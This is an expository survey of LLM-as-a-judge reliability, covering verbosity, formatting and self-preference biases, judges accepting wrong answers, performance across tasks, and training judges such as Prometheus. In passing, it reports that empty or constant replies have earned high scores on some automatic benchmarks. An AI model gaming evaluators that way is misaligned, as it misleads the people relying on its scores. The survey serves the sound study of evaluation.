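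Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer responses even when they are no clearer or more accurate. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with a "repetitive list": they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals. One padded answer, about molecular biology, explained transcription and translation twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did in 2 (8.7%). GPT-3.5 described the padded biology answer as more detailed and accurate, while GPT-4 marked it down for repetition.

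Three years later, Norman and colleagues found almost no link between the length of responses and judges' choices. For each of 21 judges, they calculated the correlation between the difference in the two responses' lengths and the judge's choice, and every correlation was below 0.011. They concluded that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially, but warned that they had used only one prompt and one measure.

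These two tests measure different things. The repetitive list adds padding without changing the content, so a preference for the longer version is almost certainly a mistake. The correlation comes from answers by different chatbots, in which length and quality vary together. If the shorter answers were slightly better, an unbiased judge would show a negative correlation, and a correlation of zero would be a sign of bias towards length.

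Opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose a judge picks the longer response in 70 of 100 pairs of travel stories, and the shorter response in 70 of 100 pairs of solutions to arithmetic problems. Over all 200 pairs, it picks the longer response half the time, although length may have influenced it in both sets.

Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026) gives figures from the company's own comparisons of language models. When models generated research queries, the winning answers were shorter, averaging 1,617 tokens against 1,908 for the others. When models checked research queries, the winners were longer, averaging 1,565 tokens against 1,375. This wasn't a controlled test, and the judges may have been right to want brevity in one task and thoroughness in the other. Still, an average over many tasks could hide both patterns.

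Controlled tests on newer models still find some bias. When Yang and colleagues added the same harmless padding to responses, their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five judges on expanded responses, using a scale where zero means no preference and positive scores favour the longer version. Llama and two Gemini models scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o scored −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. All five usually recognised when a shorter response was incomplete.

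Formatting had a stronger effect than position in Soumik's tests. The judges mostly preferred text with markdown (the simple code behind headings, bullet points and bold type) to similar material in plain prose. This style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias never exceeded 0.04. Converting all responses to plain text before judging would remove the difference, but would also discard formatting that readers find useful.

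The benchmarks used to check judges can hide these biases. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built simple programs that looked only at the surface form of two responses. One such program matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match half. A judge swayed by the same surface features would look fairly accurate. RewardBench's designers tried to prevent this by making sure the preferred responses were not longer than the rejected ones. As a result, picking the shorter response is now correct in 59.7% of pairs, which makes a judge biased towards short responses look more accurate than it is.

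Soumik also compared nine remedies for bias. The most successful, "Combined Budget", raised agreement with the benchmark labels by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This brought Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71.0% agreement, the best result of any combination of judge and remedy in the study, for about a tenth of a cent per judgement. GPT-4o and the larger Gemini model improved too little to rule out chance. A remedy that works for one judge may therefore do little for another, possibly because their biases differ to begin with.

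### A judge's own writing

Zheng and colleagues used the term "self-enhancement bias" for a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. They compared each chatbot's win rate when people judged and when models judged. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 judged. But both judges also favoured some other chatbots, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to say whether the bias existed.

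A judge that prefers its own answers may be right, because a strong model tends to write good answers. To tell whether the preference is bias, researchers need a separate measure of quality, not just more data. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 out of 10 and a rival's answers 7, while experts give them 7.5 and 7. If the judge and the experts use the scale in the same way, half of the judge's one-point gap reflects better answers and the other half is bias.

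*Play Favorites* (2025) applies a statistical version of this reasoning to more than 5,000 responses with expert human ratings and scores from nine LLM judges. The method is meant to separate self-bias from real differences in the models' ability. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically scored their own responses higher than the quality justified. They also overrated responses from other models in their respective families.

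This is stronger evidence than a comparison of win rates, but it defines quality by the experts' opinions, so anything they overlooked would count as bias. It also doesn't show that the judges recognised their own writing, though the effect on a leaderboard is the same whether or not they did. A model may favour the same features when it judges as when it writes, and related models probably learned to favour similar features from similar training.

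Because of the family effect, replacing a judge with another model from the same family is not enough. A developer who compares systems from two companies would do better to use a judge from a third, or several judges from different families. Even this may not help when the judge compares people's work with models' work. In the German law study, for example, Gemini and Qwen rated answers from many different models too highly. Human ratings of a sample are the only direct check on that kind of error.

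### Accepting wrong answers

A judge can also fail to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders, and counted how often it accepted an incorrect answer as correct.

| What GPT-4 had to do | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Compare the answers | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem, then compare the answers | 6 of 20 |
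| Compare the answers with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it misgraded. In one, a man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. As a judge, GPT-4 correctly worked out the three subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them to get $295 and declared the second chatbot right. GPT-4 answered $280 when given the problem on its own.

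This probably happens because a judge's output depends on its whole prompt, including the answers it is judging. The figure $295 was already in the text when GPT-4 reached the total, which made GPT-4 more likely to write it. In a question about the prices of fruit, both chatbots gave the same wrong answer, and GPT-4 called both accurate, although it got the question right when asked separately.

This also explains why having GPT-4 solve the problem first helped only partly. The chatbots' answers were still in the prompt, and GPT-4 often copied their mistakes into its own solution. For the reference answer, the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate prompt without the chatbots' answers, then pasted its solution into the judging prompt. GPT-4 received no outside help, so the improvement came from separating the two steps. Ten questions are too few for precise error rates, but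 the drop from 14 to 3 is large.

A reference answer that the judge writes works only if the judge can solve the problem. If it can't, the reference may be wrong, and the judge may then reject correct answers or accept bad ones. For such problems, the reference has to come from a person, a stronger model or a program that can check the result.

The evidence on how current models grade responses to questions they can't answer is mostly indirect. Norman and colleagues did not record which JudgeBench questions each judge could answer itself, so their results don't show whether a judge made mistakes because it lacked the knowledge or because it was misled despite having it.

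Judges also seem to be better at recognising good work than at catching bad work. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research group at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models checked feedback written by language models. The judges recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time, but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. A high position on a chatbot leaderboard did not predict good judgement.

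If the error rates are known, they can be used to correct an overall pass rate. Let *a* be the share of valid items that the judge passes, *b* the share of invalid items that it passes, and *q* the pass rate it reports. The true share of valid items is then

$$p = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

With *a* = 0.96 and *b* = 0.75, a reported pass rate of 90% means that only about 71% of the items are valid. An error of one point in *q* moves this corrected figure by almost five points, and the correction does not identify which items are invalid. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a more elaborate version, which estimates each judge's two error rates from five sets of human-labelled data. That version's largest error was 1.2%, half that of the best panel of the 14 models.

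Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in judges that looked very stable. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence allowed. The researchers made some harmless edits, such as reordering clauses, and others that human raters agreed changed the correct verdict. When set to be at least 90% stable under harmless edits, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of those edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They were better at noticing when an edit broadened a claim, such as from one river basin to all of them, than when it made the claim more confident, such as by dropping "may".

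A judge that returned the same score for everything would pass every test of stability, so tests for bias need to include changes that ought to alter the verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND for testing judges. According to Usami and colleagues, it varies formatting, wording and length, and also makes changes that should reverse the correct label. They also note that empty replies, or the same reply to every prompt, have earned high scores on some automatic benchmarks.

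### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026, Google set out a three-part method for auditing LLM judges, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), an article on the trade news site IT Brief. Google calls the judges "subjective models with their own distinct biases" and advises companies to examine them as carefully as the systems they assess.

The first of the three parts Lagonsin reports is a stability check. The developer runs the judge several times on the same text and measures how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. This is a useful check on the rubric, but Qwen 3 8B would pass it easily. Google lists position bias among the known problems, yet none of the three parts, as Lagonsin reports them, includes a test with the order of the answers reversed. Norman and colleagues require that test in their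 validation procedure. They also advise at least three repeat runs, tests on at least two different kinds of benchmark, and a check for position bias whenever a judge's repeatability is above 0.95.

The next step is to compare the judge with human experts, using a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa so that a lenient judge doesn't look accurate just because most of the test items are good. The figures from AICET show how large this effect can be. If 90% of items are valid, a judge that passes 96% of the valid ones and catches 25% of the invalid ones agrees with the experts 89% of the time, but its kappa is only about 0.25.

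Google recommends using several judges and giving each a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. In one example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked this reply against a single rule on regulated advice, but found none when it checked the reply against a long document containing the same rule. Every model they tested became less consistent as the list of rules grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did.

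Google also suggests running at least two different models on the same text and comparing their scores, so that a disagreement can alert the team to a problem without immediate human review. Agreement is less informative, because different models often make the same mistakes. Podkopaev recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated (*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, 2026). Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over five runs of Qwen3-1.7B, its accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, which is still worse than guessing.

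## Does one judge work across different tasks?

The claim that one judge works across many tasks can mean three things: that a developer can use the judge for a new task by rewriting its instructions, that its verdicts on the new task are accurate, or that passing a test on one task is a good reason to trust it on another. Anyone can ask a model to mark a law exam, but its marks may be wrong even if it has judged news summaries well.

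### A new task from a new criterion

The prompt below is invented, but its definition of relevance follows the one in Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*:

```
You are grading a piece of text.

Context: [a news article]
Text to grade: [a summary of the article]

Criterion: relevance. Does the text select the important
information and leave out redundancies?

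Reply with a whole number from 1 to 5.
```

The developer can turn this summary judge into a dialogue judge by replacing the criterion with "engagingness. Is the text dull or interesting?" The program then fills the two slots with a conversation and the next reply, and everything else stays the same. A word-counting formula such as ROUGE can't be edited this way.

General-purpose models can be set up to judge different tasks through prompts, usually without further training. Of the 134 studies covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, 132 set up their judges through prompts, and only ten gave a model further training. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tried 37 general-purpose models as judges, and 30 reliably returned a verdict in the required format. The researchers then used the same few prompt templates for eight tasks,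 from spotting phishing instructions to checking whether two statements mean the same thing.

### JUDGE-BENCH

The fullest test of the 2024 models' accuracy across tasks is JUDGE-BENCH, which Bavaresco and colleagues assembled from 20 existing datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items. They ran 11 models on it, mostly with the instructions the human raters had received. They compared the models' judgments with the human ones using Cohen's kappa for labels such as "safe" or "unsafe" and rank correlation for ratings on a scale.

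GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28 across the datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The table gives some of the results behind that average. The last column shows how well a single human rater matched the combined human label, where the researchers could estimate it.

| What the judge decides | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Mixtral-8x22B | Gemini 1.5 | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which response follows the instruction (LLMBar, ordinary pairs) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.79 | – |
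| The same, with pairs built to mislead judges | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.29 | – |
| Whether a summary fits the facts of its article (QAGS) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – |
| Whether a logical argument is sound | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| How serious a medical question is and how risky the answer | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 | – |
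| Whether a chatbot's reply is safe (DICES-990) | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.12 | 0.27 |

On ratings, GPT-4o's correlation averaged 0.50. It ranged from 0.17 for one set of Chinese-to-English translations to 0.82 for solutions to school mathematics problems.

No model was best at everything. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on verbosity and on whether a reply was plausible in its conversation, while the two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency. All the models were poor at judging whether a reply was engaging, the criterion in the example above. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help. Worked examples and rephrased instructions did not consistently help on three of the hardest datasets either. On one safety dataset, Llama-3.1-70B's kappa fell from −0.13 to −0.36 when the researchers explained safety more fully in the prompt.

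#### How good could a judge be?

Bavaresco and colleagues call one human rater's agreement with the combined label an upper bound, because a judge can hardly be expected to match that label better than a person does. They note that the bound is an estimate and a judge may exceed it, as GPT-4o did on machine-written recipes, with a correlation of 0.78 against a bound of 0.65.

The bound can also look high when people barely agree. Each rater's own score is part of the combined score, so the two are related even if the raters have nothing in common. With three raters whose scores have an average correlation of *r*, the expected correlation between one rater and the average of all three is roughly

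$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 2r}{3}}$$

With three raters whose scores are unrelated (*r* = 0), the bound is 0.58. In NewsRoom, a collection of news summaries with three raters each, the bound is 0.62, and the raters agree very little (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11). GPT-4o's 0.59 is close to this bound, which is itself close to the 0.58 that unrelated raters would produce.

Comparing a judge with human raters is more informative when the raters agree with each other. For everyday conversations, the raters' alpha was 0.59, and GPT-4o reached 0.69 against an upper bound of 0.79. For logical arguments, the labels left no room for disagreement, so GPT-4o's kappa of only 0.42 reflects its own errors.

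#### Refusals and invalid replies

Some models would not give a verdict on sensitive texts. When they were asked to classify medical questions and answers, they often gave explanations or general help instead. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each unusable reply with a random label so that every model had the same number of verdicts.

Assigning random labels where a model gives no valid one can lower its score a great deal. GPT-4o gave a valid label for only 35% of the medical items. Even if all of those had been correct, the random labels would have held its kappa to about 0.35. Leaving out the refusals would have measured how well GPT-4o judges when it answers, but a developer who needs a label for every item also needs to know how often it answers.

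Refusals explain only some of the poor results on safety. Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemini 1.5 gave valid labels for at least 96% of the medical items and still scored around zero. On DICES, nearly all the replies were valid, but the models tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe", so they were stricter than the raters.

Biskupski and Kleber found much better results on a different kind of safety question. GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters agreed closely with human labels on tasks such as detecting instructions for illegal activity. Their 534 items were mostly clearer cases, and one person's labels were the standard, whereas DICES collects many people's views of debatable conversations. "Safety" is therefore too broad a category in which to call a judge reliable. Refusals were a problem here too, and the researchers had to drop o1, o1-mini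 and o3-mini because OpenAI's content filters blocked the texts they were supposed to judge.

#### Experts and non-experts

On graded ratings, every model in JUDGE-BENCH correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely more on surface features, which models also pick up. By contrast, on the SummEval summaries, which both groups rated, Qwen2.5-32B matched the experts moderately well and the crowdworkers hardly at all.

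Both findings can be true because the comparisons differ. In SummEval, experts and non-experts rated the same texts, whereas in JUDGE-BENCH they mostly rated different material. For example, professional translators scored translations, while non-experts judged whether a reply would be plausible in a telephone call. A model that is worse at judging translations will therefore appear to agree more with non-experts, regardless of who does the rating.

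JUDGE-BENCH reports separate results for experts and crowdworkers on one shared set of conversations, DICES-350. GPT-4o's kappa was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowdworkers. These results don't support the idea that models' judgments are closer to those of non-experts.

The benchmark also found that all the models agreed with people more closely about human-written text than about machine-written text. This finding calls for similar caution, because the two kinds of text came from different tasks. But the German law study compared human-written and machine-written answers on the same cases, and its main judge also did worse on the machine-written ones.

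### Does the judge apply the criteria it receives?

Changing the criterion in a prompt helps only if the judge then assesses that quality and not another. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found signs that GPT-3.5 did not. When they asked it to score one quality of the SummEval summaries, its scores sometimes correlated better with people's ratings of a different quality. Some similarity between scores for different qualities is natural, because good writing is often good in several ways at once, but GPT-3.5's scores for the four qualities were more alike than the human scores were.

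To test this directly, Hu and colleagues made edits that should lower some scores and leave others alone. One summary begins "Josh wants to buy a tablet and doesn't know which brand he should choose." Changing this to "Josh want to buying a tablet and doesn't knows" should lower the score for grammar but not the score for informativeness. Deleting the sentence about Josh's plan to call a friend should do the reverse. For a criterion *c* and a type of edit *p*, they measured the average fall in the judge's score *M* over *N* texts:

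$$\Delta(c, p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[M(x_k, c) - M(p(x_k), c)\big]$$

The score for *c* should fall clearly when the edit damages the quality that *c* describes, and should not fall otherwise. The researchers applied 18 types of edit to 1,000 texts and had people check which scores each edit ought to affect. They report that the judges, including GPT-4, confused the criteria. These models are now old, but the method would work on any judge.

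Researchers sometimes cause the mismatch by giving the judge different instructions from those the human raters had. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compares three sets of instructions that earlier studies gave to judges of fluency in SummEval. The original raters scored the quality of individual sentences from 1 to 5, seeing five summaries at a time. One set told the judge to consider spelling and word choice on a three-point scale. Another described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third gave no definition. A low correlation with the human ratings could then mean either that the judge failed to follow its instructions or that it followed instructions the raters never saw.

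#### When the criteria conflict

A judge also needs instructions on which criteria matter most. Suppose response A is accurate but unclear, response B is clear but inaccurate, and the rubric lists accuracy and clarity without giving their weights. The rubric then allows either response to win, since A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if accuracy counts for 70% of the score, and B wins by the same margin if clarity does.

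*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines what judges do in such cases. In one experiment, the researchers knew which of five yes-or-no criteria each response met. A response could win only if it did at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. The judges were not to decide by counting criteria. In 577 cases, a judge picked a winner that the rule did not support, and picked it again when the order changed. In all of these cases, the judge chose the response that met more criteria.

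Better reasoning helped judges carry out a stated rule, but it can't recover a priority that the rubric leaves out. The judge then applies its own weighting, and it may agree with a human rater only because the rater has the same habit. That weighting may not suit a new task. Counting how many criteria an answer meets may be harmless for travel advice but dangerous for medical advice, where one wrong dose should outweigh any number of clear sentences. The proposed remedy is to check whether every weighting the rubric permits would give the same verdict. If not, whoever wrote the rubric has to set the priority.

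A rubric's wording matters as well as its weighting. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites evidence that judges of safety change their verdicts when a rubric is rephrased. It also reports that representative examples increase judges' agreement with human raters, while too much complexity reduces it.

### Medicine

The healthcare review collected the results of studies that had compared judges with human experts:

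| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

These figures are encouraging and much better than JUDGE-BENCH's average. But each row draws on at most 13 of the 134 studies, and researchers may be more likely to publish results when a judge works. The studies also used different models, so the ranges reflect differences between judges as well as between tasks.

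Judges generally did best on narrow questions. They agreed with experts 89% of the time on whether statements about hospital stays were correct, and 73% on the quality of mental health counselling. The lowest figure, 66%, came from GPT-5.2 on the fine-grained task of classifying a medical term as a correct match, too broad, too narrow or unrelated.

The human standard a judge is compared against could matter as much as the task. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%. Matching at least one expert is easier because the more the experts disagree, the more answers count as correct.

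The failures the review describes include judges mistaking fluency for accuracy and clear organisation for completeness. In one study of clinical summaries, the judges' scores for some qualities followed the experts' scores less closely than BERTScore did, although BERTScore has no medical criteria.

### Law

The gap was much larger on an exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write a legal judgment under exam conditions. The official examining committee marked the three judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o then marked them using criteria from the committee's documents and a correct legal analysis of the case.

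| Author of the script | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee, use of legal provisions (out of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three scripts, while GPT-4o passed them comfortably. GPT-4o also barely distinguished the best script from the worst, which the committee put 29 points apart. The committee and GPT-4o gave GPT-4.1 and Claude similar marks for language and style, which carried ten points. Their marks differed most on the use of legal provisions, by 28 points per script, followed by the analysis of the facts, by 19 to 22 points. The scripts cited provisions that did not exist or did not apply, but they looked professional enough to impress even the committee at first.

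Three scripts on one case are too few to show how often this happens, and the committee apparently knew it was marking AI systems, which may have made it stricter. Still, GPT-4o didn't notice that the legal citations were wrong, even with a reference analysis and official criteria.

GPT-5.4-mini did far better at grading German exam answers. It is a newer model, and Nagl and colleagues also gave it a more detailed rubric, with separate marks for stating the question, defining the legal terms, applying them to the facts and drawing the conclusion. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered most.

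### Interpreting interviews

In some tasks, a good answer has to go beyond a speaker's words to what the speaker meant. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write a one-sentence interpretation of each of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations through Amazon's evaluation service, and trained people rated a sample of 60.

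The judge's ranking of the five models had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, which is not statistically significant with so few models. The same two models were at the bottom of both rankings. Han and colleagues therefore recommend such judges for eliminating weak models, not for choosing among good ones.

Individual scores were less useful. The judge gave 59 of the 60 sampled interpretations the top mark for coherence. For faithfulness, it marked down inferences that people rated highly. When one speaker said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 because the astonishment was "not explicitly stated". The judge also gave full marks for faithfulness to an interpretation that people scored at 2.22, which took another speaker's remark, "Mmm, for math teacher.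 Yeah, okay", as describing extensive experience as an educator.

The judge may have penalised astonishment because it was following instructions, not because it judged poorly. Under Amazon's definition of faithfulness, the judge had to look for unsupported information, while the human raters used a rubric that rewarded implied meaning. The judge's criterion was carried over from factual question answering and did not suit this task. The full marks it gave the invented career are harder to excuse, since the words did not support that interpretation either.

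### Other languages

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges stay accurate when the language changes. They translated pairs of answers about images into 24 languages and had 22 models pick the better answer. In one pair, the worse answer describes a bench inscription that is not in the image. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite flagged this error in English, but in French it chose the same answer and credited it with identifying the inscription.

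The table shows accuracy on one of the benchmark's two parts.

| Judge | English | Kazakh | Average of 25 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 51.9% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.2% | 37.9% | 40.8% |

GPT-5's scores barely changed with the language, even for Kazakh, which has far less training text. Flash-Lite was as poor in English as in the other languages, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on average in the other languages than in English. The results for this part of the benchmark therefore do not support Laskar and colleagues' claim that some cheaper models collapse in other languages despite strong results in English. Scores varied far more between models than between languages. Flash-Lite scored below the 50% that guessing would give, perhaps partly because the researchers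 counted unreadable replies as wrong.

Translating the pairs keeps their content the same across languages, which makes the comparison fair. But a test on translated text doesn't show how well GPT-5 would judge a text by a Kazakh writer on a local subject, or whether it would notice a phrase that is grammatical but sounds foreign.

### Tests with models from 2026

The best recent evidence comes from Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). In September they gave three fast, low-priced models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) 5,003 judging decisions from seven benchmarks. All three models received the same criteria, without examples or adjustment to the task.

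The judges matched the human label 70% to 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions about chemistry answers and medical chatbots. Their results varied much more on graded criteria. The table compares the judges with single human raters, each measured against the other raters. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, gives partial credit for near misses. The judges' figure is an average that includes Jev, a classifier that picks from fixed answers without writing text.

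| Material | Judges: exact match | One person: exact match | Judges: weighted kappa | One person: weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 14–30% | 51% | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot replies (FED) | 58–61% | 64% | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues (FED) | 47–57% | 65% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Long answers to questions | 65–72% | 55% | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in Topical Chat | 59–66% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.46 |
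| Replies in Persona Chat | 58–61% | 73% | 0.50 | 0.52 |

By weighted kappa, the judges did about as well as a person on everything except the essays. This comparison slightly favours the judges, because their scores were compared with an average that included one more rating than the average used for the person. The judges' exact-match rates are less impressive next to simple baselines. For the long answers, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched 68% of the labels. On a further set of chatbot replies, giving every reply the same score matched 60% of the labels, while the judges matched 39% to 55%.

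The judges marked the essays too harshly. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how much to forgive in a learner's English. Rounding also widened the gap, because nearly half of the average human scores fell midway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. Perplexity's Decider, a model trained to choose among fixed answers, still did as well as a person, matching 51% of the essay labels.

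The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all six kinds of material in the table and on the further set of chatbot replies. This held when they used more reasoning, when they read the whole rubric at once instead of one criterion at a time, and when the researchers switched to each company's more expensive model. Switching to a stronger model from the same company therefore does not reliably fix a mismatch with human standards.

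Some weaknesses seem to have shrunk since 2024. The strongest judge in the language study was nearly as accurate in Kazakh as in English, and newer models rarely give unreadable verdicts on ordinary text. Scores on dialogue also look better. In JUDGE-BENCH, GPT-4o's correlation with the graded labels was 0.26 on Topical Chat and 0.22 on Persona Chat, while the 2026 judges reached weighted kappas of 0.53 and 0.50 on samples from the same collections. Part of that improvement may come from the data, because the two teams probably handled the ratings differently. Bavaresco and colleagues found almost no agreement among the Topical Chat raters (an alpha of 0.08), while Rao and Callison-Burch found a fair amount.

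### What a check on one task is worth

A judge's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. If GPT-4o's kappas in JUDGE-BENCH were normally distributed, about two-thirds of tasks would fall between −0.04 and 0.60, a range from useless to good. Rankings of judges are not much more stable, and they shifted considerably between MT-Bench and JudgeBench.

A judge that does well on a task can do badly when the task changes even slightly. Gemini 1.5 was 0.05 behind GPT-4o on LLMBar's ordinary pairs but 0.29 behind on the misleading pairs, although the judge had to pick the response that followed the instruction in both cases. The healthcare review describes a similar drop for Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model. Its kappa fell from 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form to 0.24 when researchers had altered them.

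A correction that improves scores on one task can also make them worse on another. GPT-4o was far too generous to the Polish exam scripts, while the 2026 judges were too harsh on the learners' essays. A developer who learned from the first case to subtract points would make the second worse. The models differed between the two cases, but so did the human markers' standards, which a judge cannot reliably apply unless someone writes them down.

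Bavaresco and colleagues recommend testing a judge against human labels for the particular task before using it. Such a test can be fairly small. For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which measures the values that AI agents act on, three psychologists scored 100 of the agents' task records with the same rubric as the LLM judge. The researchers chose records that covered different models, levels of difficulty and ranges of the judge's scores, and the psychologists did not know which model they were scoring. On 1,080 rubric items, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points, the judge gave the same score as the psychologists 91.8% of the time. This figure may overstate the judge's reliability if most items earned the same score. The most common error, which a developer could act on, was giving full credit for a criterion that the agent had only partly met.

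## Do judges trained for the job carry over to new tasks?

Further training usually makes a small model a better judge, even on tests it did not train on. But a trained judge can do much worse when the format or the criteria change, and the best general-purpose models still tend to do better on unfamiliar tasks.

### Why train a judge?

In 2023 the main alternative to a trained judge was paying for GPT-4. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, estimated that evaluating four models in four sizes each on 1,000 items could cost over $2,000. They also wanted a judge that stays the same, and a downloaded model changes only when its user changes it, unlike a model behind a commercial service. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, add privacy as a reason for using one, since texts sent to an outside company may leak.

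These reasons are weaker now, because anyone can download a capable general-purpose model and run it privately. In *RankJudge* (2026), a comparison of 21 judges, the downloadable Gemma 4 31B cost $0.0023 per comparison, less than a tenth of the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, but scored 264 Elo points lower. A trained judge therefore has to give better verdicts than a general-purpose model of similar cost.

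### The Prometheus recipe

Prometheus is a judge that gives a response a score from 1 to 5 according to a rubric the user supplies. Kim and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand these to 1,000. One asks whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss.
2. GPT-4 wrote 20 requests to suit each rubric, which made 20,000.
3. For each request, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one to deserve each score from 1 to 5, and an explanation of each score. It also wrote a second top-scoring response to serve as the reference answer.
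4. The researchers trained Llama-2-Chat, a model from Meta, on the resulting 100,000 examples. Given the request, response, rubric and reference answer, it learned to write GPT-4's explanation followed by the score.

The last step is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. If *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to the explanation and score *y* after the input *x*, training adjusts the model to reduce

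$$L = -\log P(y \mid x)$$

This quantity shrinks as GPT-4's words become more probable. Each score appears equally often in the examples, so favouring one of them gives the model no advantage.

The scores in this dataset are unusual because GPT-4 started from a score and wrote a response to match, instead of grading finished responses. Prometheus therefore learned to recognise what GPT-4 writes to match a score of 3, for example, which may differ from what a person would give a 3.

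Other judges were trained differently. PandaLM learned from GPT-3.5's choices between paired responses from five models. JudgeLM learned from GPT-4's scores for both responses in each of 100,000 pairs.

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, wanted one judge for both pointwise and pairwise judging. They paired up the five responses to each request, which gives ten pairs, and had GPT-4 explain how the responses in each pair differed. They then trained one copy of a model on scores and another on pairs, and merged the two. In the simplest form of merging, each parameter (one of the numbers that determine a model's output) becomes a weighted average:

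$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pointwise}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pairwise}}$$

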